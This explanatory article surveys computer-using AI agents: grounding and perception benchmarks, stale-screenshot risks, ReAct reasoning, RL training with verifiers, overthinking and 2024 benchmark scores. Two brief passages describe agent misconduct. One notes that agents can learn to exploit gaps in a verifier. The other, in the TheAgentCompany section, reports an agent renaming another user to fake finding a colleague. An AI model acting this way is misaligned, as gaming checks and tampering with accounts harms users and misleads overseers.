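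Three months later, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced the model behind Operator. It combined the vision of GPT-4o, then the company's general-purpose model, with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. Before each action, the model reasoned in text about the current and earlier screenshots. It needed no special connection to a website or operating system. The model outscored Anthropic's system on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks.

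OpenAI published results from a handful of tasks, each attempted ten times. The model put together a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist every time, but found a suitable house on the property site Redfin only three times. It also succeeded three times when asked for a wheelchair-accessible concert hall in London, and eight times when the request gave an exact finishing time and told it to check the site's filters. In an unfamiliar text editor, it succeeded four times. OpenAI said the model struggled with interfaces it had rarely encountered in training, often resorting to trial and error, and edited text imprecisely. Ten attempts are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but the concert hall results show how much the wording of a request could matter.

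### Measuring how well a model points

Grounding means matching an intended action to the right element or position on the screen. To test it, researchers give a model a screenshot and an instruction, such as "delete file or folder", and ask where to click. They have already drawn a box around the correct target. For $N$ instructions, where $(x_i, y_i)$ is the model's point and $B_i$ is the correct box, accuracy is the share of points that fall inside:

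$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[(x_i, y_i) \in B_i\right]$$

The original ScreenSpot benchmark has 1,272 instructions for phones, websites and desktop programs, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). Its screenshots often show only part of a screen, which makes the targets relatively large. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version that uses full screens from 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel, and from three operating systems. Experienced users of the software recorded its 1,581 instructions.

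The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in the original. If a harness shrank such a screenshot to 1440 by 810 pixels, the average target would be about 29 pixels wide, roughly the size of one of the squares that an encoder like UI-TARS's turns into numbers.

The best model in early 2025, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9% of the targets. It did better on elements with text (28.1%) than on icons (4.0%), and GPT-4o scored 0.8%. OS-Atlas-7B's accuracy rose to 40.2% when Li and colleagues zoomed in on the area around its first guess and had it try again. It reached 48.1% when GPT-4o suggested where to look, for example near a related button. So GPT-4o could use the way programs arrange their controls to narrow the search, even though it could hardly ever give the right coordinates itself.

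By October 2025, *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reached 52.8% with a small model trained to narrow its search in stages. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra without tools. On the same test, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3%. Astra still misses about one target in 14, but the targets are tiny controls in specialist software. A date field on an airline's website is usually bigger and has a label.

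### Reading a picture is harder than pointing at a button

A model with a high grounding score may still misunderstand parts of the screen. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were due to errors of visual perception. The most common of these errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

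The 73% comes from a separate language model that sorted the errors by cause, and a second one arrived at almost the same share, 72%. Images accompanied 58% of the questions, and the Google researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical ones, while the models did the reverse.

The researchers also grouped the questions into sets of four similar versions and measured how often a model answered all four correctly in each of four attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the visual sets and 92.5% on the mathematical and rule-following ones. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra narrowed the gap, scoring 90.2% and 98.3%. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose 42.4 points on the mathematical sets but only 3.1 on the visual ones.

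*HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models. Neither test involves operating a computer or includes tools, such as page code, that could help an agent. But some parts of a booking require the same visual skills. To choose seats for Maya and Thomas from a screenshot, an agent has to tell free seats from taken ones, count rows and check that two seats are side by side. If it gets any of these wrong, it could choose the wrong seat even if it clicks accurately.

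### Screens that change before the click

Even a model with perfect vision can act on an outdated screenshot, because the page may change between the harness taking the screenshot and the model producing an action. In tests by Guan and colleagues, GPT-5.4, working from screenshots, took an average of 23 seconds to complete tasks that a person finished in about 4. If the model decides to click "Continue" and a travel insurance offer then pops up with its "Add" button in the same place, the click will add the insurance.

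Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. An operating system can solve it for files by locking a file so that it can't change between the check and the use. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that agents have no equivalent lock for web pages. The page keeps running its own timers and loading new content, and the browser handles the agent's clicks like any others. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents that control a whole desktop. Sending coordinates to a virtual mouse works with any application, but it leaves a gap between looking at the screen and clicking.

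Choosing an element by number helps if the button has moved, but not if the fare beside it has risen from $790 to $840. *Atomicity for Agents* proposes checking the page for relevant changes immediately before each action. This shortens the risky period, although the page can still change after the check. The harness also has to recognise which changes are relevant. Clocks and rotating adverts constantly change a screenshot, so Han compared features of the page's code instead of pixels when checking whether an action had worked.

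When an agent places an order through a programming interface, the seller's server can compare the fare in the order with the current one and reject the order if they differ. On a website that only displays the new total, the agent has to notice the change itself.

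## What does step-by-step reasoning add to acting?

To notice that a fare has changed, an agent has to compare the new total with the one it expected. A language model can make that comparison in writing, by producing ordinary text about the situation before it chooses an action. Researchers call this text reasoning, a thought or a chain of thought. If the harness keeps it in the prompt, the model can use it at later steps.

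Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon trip has found two seats at $790 each and two step-free rooms at $210 a night, but hasn't paid for anything yet. The run might continue like this:

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flights and rooms both need booking. Step-free rooms are scarcer than seats, so the rooms come first. | Select two step-free rooms for 13 to 16 March | The page shows a total of $1,260 |
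| 2 | Clicking "Reserve" should open a payment form for $1,260. | Click "Reserve" | The page says the rooms have sold out |
| 3 | No payment form opened, so there is no reservation. The fares come to $1,580, which leaves $1,420 for rooms, but company policy caps them at $220 a night. | Search for other step-free rooms at up to $220 | Two hotels appear, at $185 and $218 |
| 4 | The $185 hotel mentions three steps at its entrance. Six room-nights at $218 cost $1,308, and the whole trip would cost $2,888. | Select two rooms at the $218 hotel | The page shows a total of $1,308 |

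The agent uses step-by-step reasoning to split the goal into two bookings and put the riskier one first. It also predicts what a click will do, so it can check the next page against that prediction. When the page doesn't match, the agent works out what is still true and changes only the part of the plan that failed.

Without written reasoning, the model would have to go straight from the words "sold out" to its next tool call. It might choose well, but it might click "Reserve" again, or pay for the flights as if the hotel were booked. It would also have to calculate the new limit on room prices without writing down the arithmetic.

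Yao and colleagues, who developed the *ReAct* method, treated a thought as an extra kind of action. If $A$ is the set of actions that the tools allow and $L$ is the set of all possible texts, the agent chooses from a larger set:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

A thought $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$ only adds to the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. It doesn't affect the hotel's website or return an observation. But the context is the policy's only input, so once it contains the words "there is no reservation", the model is less likely to move on to the flights. This also explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move.

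### Acting alone, reasoning alone, and both

The ReAct researchers tested the idea by giving PaLM-540B, a large Google model, a few worked examples containing thoughts, actions and observations. For comparison, they gave it the same examples with the thoughts removed, and on two of the tests also with the actions and observations removed.

The researchers used two interactive tests as well as the questions about Wikipedia articles. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, which can have more than 50 locations. The agent has tasks such as finding a piece of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. WebShop is a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140.

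| Test | Acting alone | Reasoning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household games) | 45% | – | 71% |
| WebShop (shopping) | 30.1% | – | 40.0% |
| Fever (checking claims) | 58.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| HotpotQA (combining articles) | 25.7% | 29.4% | 27.4% |

The ALFWorld figures come from the best of six versions of the prompt. Even the worst version with reasoning scored 48%, better than the best version without it. When the model acted without reasoning, it failed to break goals into smaller ones or lost track of where things were. In one game it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

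Yao and colleagues also tested a version in ALFWorld whose thoughts only described the surroundings and what remained to be done. It completed 53% of tasks at best. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from planning and common sense about where an object was likely to be.

Reasoning added less on the Wikipedia questions, and the researchers read 200 runs on HotpotQA to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without searching, and none in the sample when it could search. But with search, faulty reasoning, including getting stuck in a loop, rose from 16% of failures to 47%, and another 23% of failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. The best scores came from switching between the two methods. On HotpotQA, the agent searched first and fell back on reasoning from memory if it ran out of steps, which raised its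 score to 35.1%.

Other researchers doubted that the thoughts explained the improvement in ALFWorld. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, repeated the household games with four newer models and altered the worked examples. They first moved all the thoughts to the beginning of each example instead of spreading them among the actions. Three of the four models did better, and GPT-4 rose from 23.3% to 43.3%. They then replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task. GPT-4 still did better than its original 23.3%, reaching 36.6%, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 changed by less than four points.

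Success did collapse when the examples showed a different household task from the one the model had to perform. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were largely copying from similar examples. Claude Opus, the best of the four with the original prompt, fits that conclusion less well. Its score fell from 56.6% to 30% with the stock phrase, so the content of the thoughts probably mattered for that model. All of these models were imitating reasoning that a person had written into the prompt, which is a fragile way to get a model to reason.

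### Training models to reason and act

Starting with OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, models learned long reasoning by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores the answers, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely, including the reasoning. People don't have to write out reasoning for the model to copy. If rechecking a calculation tends to produce right answers, the model learns to do it more often.

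Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming because software can check the answers. Developers can apply it to agents too, if they build software for the model to practise on and a program that inspects the result. OpenAI used it to train its Computer-Using Agent, and says the model's reasoning helps it track intermediate steps and adapt to what appears on the screen.

A tutorial from NVIDIA (2026) shows the process on a small scale, using a mock customer-service website for practice called Support Desk Lab. In a typical task, the agent must find a company's record, create a support request for a billing issue, use the contact listed on the account, set the priority and confirm that the request was saved. A program called a verifier then checks the outcome.

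NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL model with a method called group relative policy optimization. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. The method then measures how far each attempt was above or below the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If two of eight attempts succeed, $\bar{r}$ is 0.25 and $s$ is about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the output in the successful attempts more likely and the output in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need practice tasks that the model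 can already complete some of the time.

Before training, Nemotron completed 10 of 20 test tasks that NVIDIA had kept out of the training data. Afterwards it completed 17, including the original 10. If training had made no difference, the chance of all seven changes going in the same direction would be 1 in 64. In one of the original failures, the model found the right customer and entered accurate details, but saved the request with "Normal" priority instead of "Urgent". The trained model set the priority correctly before saving. The test tasks came from the same workflow as the training tasks, though, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on an unfamiliar website.

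Microsoft has also used the software's final state as the reward in reinforcement learning, according to Jaloza (2026), in *ThinkingBox*. The model then gets no reward for merely announcing success, but it can still learn to exploit gaps in the check. If a verifier for hotel bookings checked only the dates and the price, training could reward an agent for choosing rooms that Maya couldn't enter.

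Realistic practice tasks are harder to get than mock forms, because outsiders often don't know a company's rules. In October, OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) announced a partnership with Ironclad, which makes software for managing contracts. The two companies are turning contracting workflows into tasks for training and evaluating models. OpenAI wants its models to understand a company's business rules, carry out multi-step work and check the result against the original requirements. Ironclad is the first of a few software companies OpenAI plans to work with in this way.

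### The same model with and without reasoning

Reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning and its actions together, so a higher score after training doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. A cleaner test changes only whether the same model can reason between actions. Anthropic came close to this test in March 2025 with a tool called "think".

The model calls the "think" tool like any other and supplies a thought as text. The harness adds the thought to the log but doesn't fetch any information or change any records. Willison writes in *The "think" tool*, "This tool does nothing at all." Any improvement must therefore come from writing the thought or from the instructions that go with the tool.

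Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the tool on τ-bench, where an agent deals with simulated customers, follows a company's policy and changes records in a database. The share of tasks the model completed on a single try rose from 78.3% to 81.2% for retail and from 37.0% to 57.0% for airlines, where the policy is more complicated.

The version of the model that gained 20 points on the airline test also had a better prompt, with examples of how to reason about customers' requests. With the tool alone, the model beat the baseline by a smaller amount. It did about as well with extended thinking, a built-in feature that has Claude reason at length before it starts to respond. Much of the 20-point gain therefore came from showing the model what to think about, such as which rules applied and whether it had all the necessary information. The retail result is a better guide to what a pause for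 thought adds by itself.

The tool also raised Claude's average score on a set of real programming problems by 1.6%. It gave no benefit when a task needed only one tool call or had few rules to follow. Anthropic has since improved extended thinking and now recommends it over the separate tool in most cases.

These results suggest that reasoning would help most on the Lisbon trip after the hotel sells out, when the agent has to reconcile a new price with the budget, the hotel cap and Maya's needs. It would help little with a simple request for the flight's departure time.

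### When reasoning gets in the way

Agents can also reason about their environment instead of checking it. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 4,000 runs in which 19 models tried to fix real software faults. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment, and described three forms of it.

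In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps extending its plan and hardly acts. A booking agent might compare possible itineraries at length without running a search. In rogue actions, the agent issues several dependent steps at once, without waiting for results. For example, it might select the rooms, enter the names and submit the payment, even though the rooms sold out after the first step. In premature disengagement, the agent gives up or finishes based on a prediction, such as deciding that Lisbon has no suitable hotels without checking.

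The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the overthinking in each run from 0 to 10, without telling it whether the run had succeeded. Its ratings agreed closely with those of four human experts on a sample of 20 runs. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher ratings fixed fewer faults.

That correlation doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures. Weaker models may both overthink and fail because they can't make sense of the software. The smaller models in the study tended to overthink more, and the full-size DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, overthought about as little as a comparable model without reasoning training.

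Comparing one model with itself at different levels of reasoning effort is more informative, and it favours longer reasoning. At high effort, o1 fixed 29.1% of the faults, compared with 21.0% at low effort. Its average overthinking rating was also slightly lower, at 2.4 instead of 2.8. An agent can reason at length without overthinking if it keeps checking its ideas against the results of its actions.

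Letting o1 use its built-in format for tool calls helped more than raising its reasoning effort. In the main experiment by Cuadron and colleagues, the model wrote its actions as text for the harness to interpret. When they switched o1 to the built-in format, its success rate at high effort rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking rating fell from 2.4 to 1.1. The same change produced a smaller gain on another benchmark, from 36% to 41%, so the researchers doubt that the format explains the whole improvement.

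The extra reasoning raised the total cost from $400 for the low-effort runs to $1,400 for the high-effort runs. A cheaper approach was to run o1 twice at low effort and keep the attempt with the lower overthinking rating, which fixed 27.3% of the faults for $800. Three attempts fixed 30.3% for $1,200, slightly better than a single high-effort attempt. This approach works when an agent can try several fixes on separate copies of a program, but not when each attempt has real consequences, such as buying plane tickets.

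Developers can also use extra computation for more actions instead of longer thoughts. OpenAI found that its Computer-Using Agent completed more OSWorld tasks when it was allowed more steps. More steps give the agent more chances to see that something has gone wrong and try again.

### What reasoning costs in time

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) measured how much time an agent spends on each part of operating a computer. They ran Agent S2, a leading open-source agent at the time, on 37 OSWorld tasks with GPT-4.1 as its main model. At each step, the main model plans an action, a smaller model finds the right coordinates, and the harness performs the action and takes a new screenshot. The main model then reflects on whether the action worked.

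Planning and reflection together took from 75% of the total time in a media player to 94% in an image editor. Finding the coordinates took 3% to 6%, and the clicks and keystrokes took about 1% to 2%. Setting up a user account with access to a single folder took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. An agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which a typical user could do in under 30 seconds.

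Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because the history in the prompt kept growing. Most of the time in the planning and reflection calls went to processing this prompt rather than writing the response. The 75% to 94% therefore comes from calling a large model twice at every step, and shortening the written thoughts would recover only part of that time. A shorter history or fewer steps could save more.

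Abhyankar and colleagues found that the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary on OSWorld. They worked out a sequence of actions by hand for each of the 369 tasks and compared these sequences with the records of 16 agents. The best agent completed 42.5% of the tasks but scored only 17.4% on the researchers' strictest measure of efficiency.

Giving an agent the page structure as an accessibility tree often helps it find the right control, but can add to the delay. Producing the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, and its text made every prompt longer. In one trial per program, adding the tree cut the number of steps from 49 to 17 in an image editor but raised it from 21 to the limit of 50 in a word processor. One trial is too few to draw conclusions about either program, but developers should measure time as well as success rate.

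Newer agents such as GPT-6 Astra are much faster, but reasoning still takes a lot of computation on long tasks. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) reported that each extra percentage point on OSWorld 2.0 required sharply more output from the model. The company has an interest in promoting a different approach, and newer models have scored higher than those it used.

### Which failures reasoning can repair

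Reasoning works best when the prompt already contains everything the agent needs. Reasoning can help it notice a sum that exceeds the budget, a rule it has overlooked or a payment made before the rooms are secured. It can also help the agent break out of a loop, if the agent recognises that it has just tried the same action twice.

A misread screen is much harder to repair this way. Suppose the agent means to select 12 March in the calendar but clicks the 19th, then misreads the highlighted date as the 12th. Its prediction appears to have come true, so comparing it with the result doesn't reveal the error, and all its later reasoning assumes the wrong date. More reasoning may not help, since it barely raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on visual questions. Reasoning is useful here only if it leads the agent to check a different source, such as the date stored in the page's code.

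Missing information causes a similar problem. Turing, a company that builds training tasks for AI, tested agents on scheduling meetings when they could see only part of other people's calendars. The agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the request gave the exact identifier of each calendar, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). The success rate fell to about 40% when the same requests described the calendars in ordinary language, because the agents first had to work out which calendar the person meant.

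An agent can sometimes find a missing detail by searching, but it has to ask if the detail isn't in any system it can reach. For example, the agent can work out by reasoning that it still needs the battery type of Maya's wheelchair, but only Maya can supply it.

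## How often did agents finish their tasks in 2024?

In 2024, agents usually failed to finish whole tasks, even when they could get all the information they needed. By then researchers had built several tests of such tasks, some on websites, some on desktop computers and one in a simulated company. When each test came out, the best agent finished between about a tenth and a quarter of the tasks. People finished more than 70% of the tasks on the tests that they also took.

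### Websites and web searches

WebArena, released in July 2023, was the standard web test of 2024. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code, and the pages a shop owner uses to manage the shop. They filled the copies with data from real sites and added a map, a calculator, a notepad and Wikipedia. The copies reset to the same state after each run, so every agent started with the same pages.

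In one of the 812 tasks, the agent has to look up Pittsburgh's art museums, find them on the map, plan an efficient route between them and write it into a file on the programming site. When the task is to answer a question, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. When the task is to take an action, a program inspects the website. For example, if the user wants to ask the forum whether they need a car in New York, the program checks that the newest post is in the "nyc" section and contains the words "a car in NYC".

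The best agent, which ran on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving something out, such as giving a customer's name without the email address.

GPT-4's WebArena score depended on one instruction in the prompt. Some WebArena tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, so the original prompt told the model to stop if it believed a task couldn't be done. With this instruction, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks and scored 11.70% overall. Removing the instruction raised its score to 14.41% but reduced the share of impossible tasks it recognised from 77.78% to 44.44%.

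The agent also did poorly on close variants of tasks it could complete. The researchers wrote the 812 tasks from 241 templates by changing details such as names. Of the 61 templates they analysed for consistency, GPT-4 completed every version of only four. Some versions were harder than others. Copying one named software project was easy, for instance, but copying all of Facebook's meant repeating the same steps many times.

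Other tests sent agents onto the live web to find answers. For *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer. One of the easiest is how many patients enrolled in a certain acne trial, according to a US government website. One of the hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the smaller figure, find the group of astronauts he trained with, and work out which member spent the least time in space. Each question has one short answer, and a program checks whether the agent's answer matches it almost exactly.

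People answered 92% of the questions correctly, taking about 6 minutes for the simplest and 17 for the most complex. GPT-4 with plugins, the add-ons that let ChatGPT browse or run code, answered 15% correctly overall and none of the hardest. That score overstated what GPT-4 could do on its own, because the researchers chose suitable plugins by hand for each question.

Scores on the GAIA benchmark rose quickly during 2024. *Long Term Memory* (2024) reports that Omne, an agent that combined GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1-preview, took first place that October with 40.53%. A table in *Eliza* (2025), published in January, lists another agent, Langfun, at 49.33% overall, with 58.06% on the easiest questions and 25% on the hardest. In the same table, AutoGPT, which drew wide attention in spring 2023, averages 5%, only slightly above the 4% for GPT-4 on its own.

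GAIA never requires an agent to book, post or upload anything, because the researchers didn't want to flood real websites with test actions. A good score is therefore evidence that an agent can research a trip, but not that it can buy the tickets.

*AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) contains 214 web searches based on people's real needs, including some that experts had carried out for their work. One task is to find the Daniel Craig film under 150 minutes on US Netflix with the highest IMDb rating. Another is to find gyms on a map and then check each gym's timetable for an early class. The benchmark leaves out questions whose answers change quickly, such as whether cheap concert tickets are still available, although anyone booking travel has to deal with questions of this kind.

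AssistantBench gives credit for answers that are close. If the right answer is a number $A$ and the agent answers $A'$, the score is

$$\max\left\{0,\ 1 - \log_{10}\frac{\max(A, A')}{\min(A, A')}\right\}$$

An agent that answers $400 when the true price is $200 scores 0.70, and one that is off by a factor of ten scores 0. Even with this generous scoring, the best system reached only 25.2% with GPT-4 Turbo and 26.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT-4 Turbo version gave the exact reference answer to only 9.9% of the questions.

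Most of that score came from a language model answering from memory, which the system used whenever its new web agent, SPA, gave up. With GPT-4 Turbo, the model scored 22.2% from memory alone, while SPA scored 11.1% and an older web agent, SeeAct, scored 4.1%. The agents lost points mainly because they gave no answer. SeeAct answered 15.5% of the questions and SPA 35.9%. SPA's answers averaged 30.9%, compared with 24.8% for answers from memory, so browsing helped when the agent finished. In the failures that Yoran and colleagues examined, the agent most often went down a wrong path or got stuck in a loop.

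### Desktops and a simulated company

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024) extended testing to the whole computer. This team is different from the Xie, Zhang and colleagues who built TravelPlanner. The 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a free operating system, and use programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. The researchers took many of the tasks from tutorials and how-to questions on forums. Many begin partway through a piece of work, with files and windows already open.

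Some requests are simple. Steel.dev's *OSWorld*, a web page that tracks scores on the test, includes the example "Can you make my computer bring back the last tab I shut down?" Other tasks involve moving information between several programs. The researchers wrote 134 scoring functions to check the results. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the small files the site stores in a browser, the function checks the browser's data for any that remain. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and an agent passes those by declaring that it can't do them.

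The best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks. It used GPT-4 and received each screen as an accessibility tree instead of a picture. No agent that worked from screenshots alone completed more than 5.80%. Computer science students who had never used the software completed 72.36%, with a median time of just under two minutes per task.

The students' score is a modest standard, because regular users of the programs would probably do better. Human baselines also vary with who takes the test. In a test by Xie and colleagues, participants completed 88% of 100 WebArena tasks, ten percentage points more than the graduate students in the original study.

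Anthropic's first computer-use system, released in October 2024, worked from screenshots alone. According to Anthropic, it completed 14.9% of OSWorld tasks, while the next best system of that kind completed 7.8%. When Anthropic raised the limit from the standard 15 steps to 50 and improved the prompt, the score rose to 22%.

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* also gives the range that chance could explain. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

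$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.149$ and $n = 369$, the 95% confidence interval runs from 11.3% to 18.5%. GPT-4's score of 12.24% with the accessibility tree lies inside that range, so Anthropic's agent may have been no better overall. Its lead over other agents that used screenshots was probably too large to be due to chance.

In December, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulated a small software firm with its own chat service, shared files, code and project planner. Language models played the agent's colleagues, each with a name, a job and specific knowledge. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours creating the 175 tasks, which cover programming, project management, finance, personnel and office administration.

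In one finance task, the agent has to complete a section of an American tax form using the firm's records. It gets five points for answering all 16 questions correctly and three for asking the finance director about two ambiguous ones. Programs check most of the work, and a language model judges the parts that are hard to check mechanically.

The best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and completed 24.0% of the tasks, taking about 29 steps and costing about $6 per task. Its partial score was 34.4%, but Xu and colleagues calculate that score in an unusual way:

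$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

Here $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent completed the whole task and 0 otherwise, so half of every score depends on finishing. The two averages imply that the agent earned about 45% of the available points across all tasks and about 27% on the tasks it didn't finish, so most of its failures weren't near misses.

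TheAgentCompany has no human baseline because Xu and colleagues couldn't afford to have professionals do the same tasks. It also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to simulate the agent's coworkers and grade some of the answers, which may have given a slight advantage to the agent using the same model.

### What agents could already do

OSWorld gives the clearest comparison between kinds of task because agents and people attempted the same tasks. In these results, GPT-4 used the accessibility tree and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used screenshots.

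| Kind of task | Tasks | GPT-4, 15 steps | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15 steps | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 20.8% | 54.2% | 41.7% | 75.0% |
| Programming and image editing | 49 | 26.5% | 24.5% | 40.8% | 73.5% |
| Browser, email and media player | 78 | 25.6% | 16.7% | 24.4% | 70.5% |
| Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 117 | 3.6% | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.8% |
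| Work across several programs | 101 | 3.0% | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.3% |

Claude completed more than half of the operating-system tasks, such as changing a setting or moving files. An agent can often do these with a typed command, which suits a language model. Claude scored lower when given more steps, but only by three tasks out of 24, which could easily be chance.

People did about equally well on every kind of task, but the agents did far worse with office documents and with work across several programs, which together made up more than half of the test. Even when allowed 50 steps, Claude completed only 11 of the 101 tasks that involved several programs. A spreadsheet has hundreds of small cells to click on, and an agent that copies figures from an email into a spreadsheet can make mistakes in either program.

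Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated firm. Agents did better at software engineering than at administration or finance, where many models completed no tasks, although most people would find filling in a form easier than writing a program. The researchers suggest that companies had concentrated on programming because it has well-known benchmarks and plenty of public training data, while administrative records are usually private. Some of the best results of 2024 were on real programming problems. In October, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 49.0% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source software that uses the projects' own tests to check each repair.

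Agents also did fairly well when they could use a programming interface instead of a screen. The same model completed 69.2% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, the simulated customer-service desk, and 46.0% of the airline tasks. Agents did far worse at planning under many constraints. In TravelPlanner, agents that had to search for their own information almost never produced an acceptable plan.

Some failures in the simulated firm happened on simple steps. A welcome message covered the file-sharing site, and an agent that read the page as text couldn't find the "x" to close it. In another task, a colleague told the agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi next, but the agent treated the job as done and never contacted her. When an agent couldn't find the person it needed to ask, it changed another user's name to that person's. Shortcuts like that could do serious damage if an agent had access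 to real accounts.

### What companies promised

Meanwhile, companies were selling agents as if they could already do this work. In January 2024, the start-up Rabbit announced the r1, a $199 pocket device built around what it called a "large action model", which would operate apps for its owner. In the launch video, the founder, Jesse Lyu, asked it to arrange a family trip to London, with flights, a hotel and a car. When the r1 reached customers that spring, it connected to four services: Spotify for music, Uber for rides, DoorDash for food and Midjourney for images. Marques Brownlee, a widely watched technology reviewer, called it "barely reviewable" because so much of what Rabbit had promised was missing.

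The London demonstration looks very optimistic compared with the benchmarks, although reviews like this don't give a success rate. The best agents couldn't reliably plan such a trip even with TravelPlanner's closed database, and booking it would also have required using several live websites.

In March, Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". Unlike Rabbit, the company published a measurement. Devin had fixed 13.86% of the problems in a sample from the original SWE-bench, or about one in seven, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system working without help.

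Cognition's demonstrations made Devin look more capable. One video showed it doing a paid job from Upwork, a site where people hire freelancers. Carl Brown, a software developer who examined the video in April, argued that Devin hadn't done what the customer asked for and had spent time fixing errors in code it had written itself.

The research company Answer.AI later tried Devin on 20 tasks of its own and published the results in January 2025. Three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive. Twenty tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the 15% success rate is close to Cognition's own benchmark result. The testers couldn't tell in advance which tasks would work, so a customer had to check all of Devin's work.

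Anthropic was more careful about its computer-use system, describing its score on OSWorld as "nowhere near human-level skill". But it also said in the launch announcement that companies including DoorDash and Replit were exploring tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps, without giving success rates for them.

### The scores since then

The table shows how scores on the five tests have changed. Only the later OSWorld score is from 2026, so current agents would probably do better on the other four tests than the table shows.

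| Test | Tasks | Best agent at release | People | Later score | Date of later score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (July 2023) | 812 | 14.4% | 78.2% | 58.1% | January 2025 | OpenAI |
| GAIA (November 2023) | 466 | 15% | 92% | 64.8% | October 2025 | HAL |
| OSWorld (April 2024) | 369 | 12.2% | 72.4% | 86.1% | October 2026 | Steel.dev |
| AssistantBench (July 2024) | 214 | 26.4%, with partial credit | – | – | – | – |
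| TheAgentCompany (December 2024) | 175 | 24.0% | – | 30.3% | 2025 | Xu and colleagues |

HAL is the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which tested 14 models on GAIA's 165 public questions. Claude Opus 4 did best, at a cost of $666 for the full set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got one fewer question right and cost $122. The later score on TheAgentCompany comes from a revised version of the paper, in which Xu and colleagues added newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among these.

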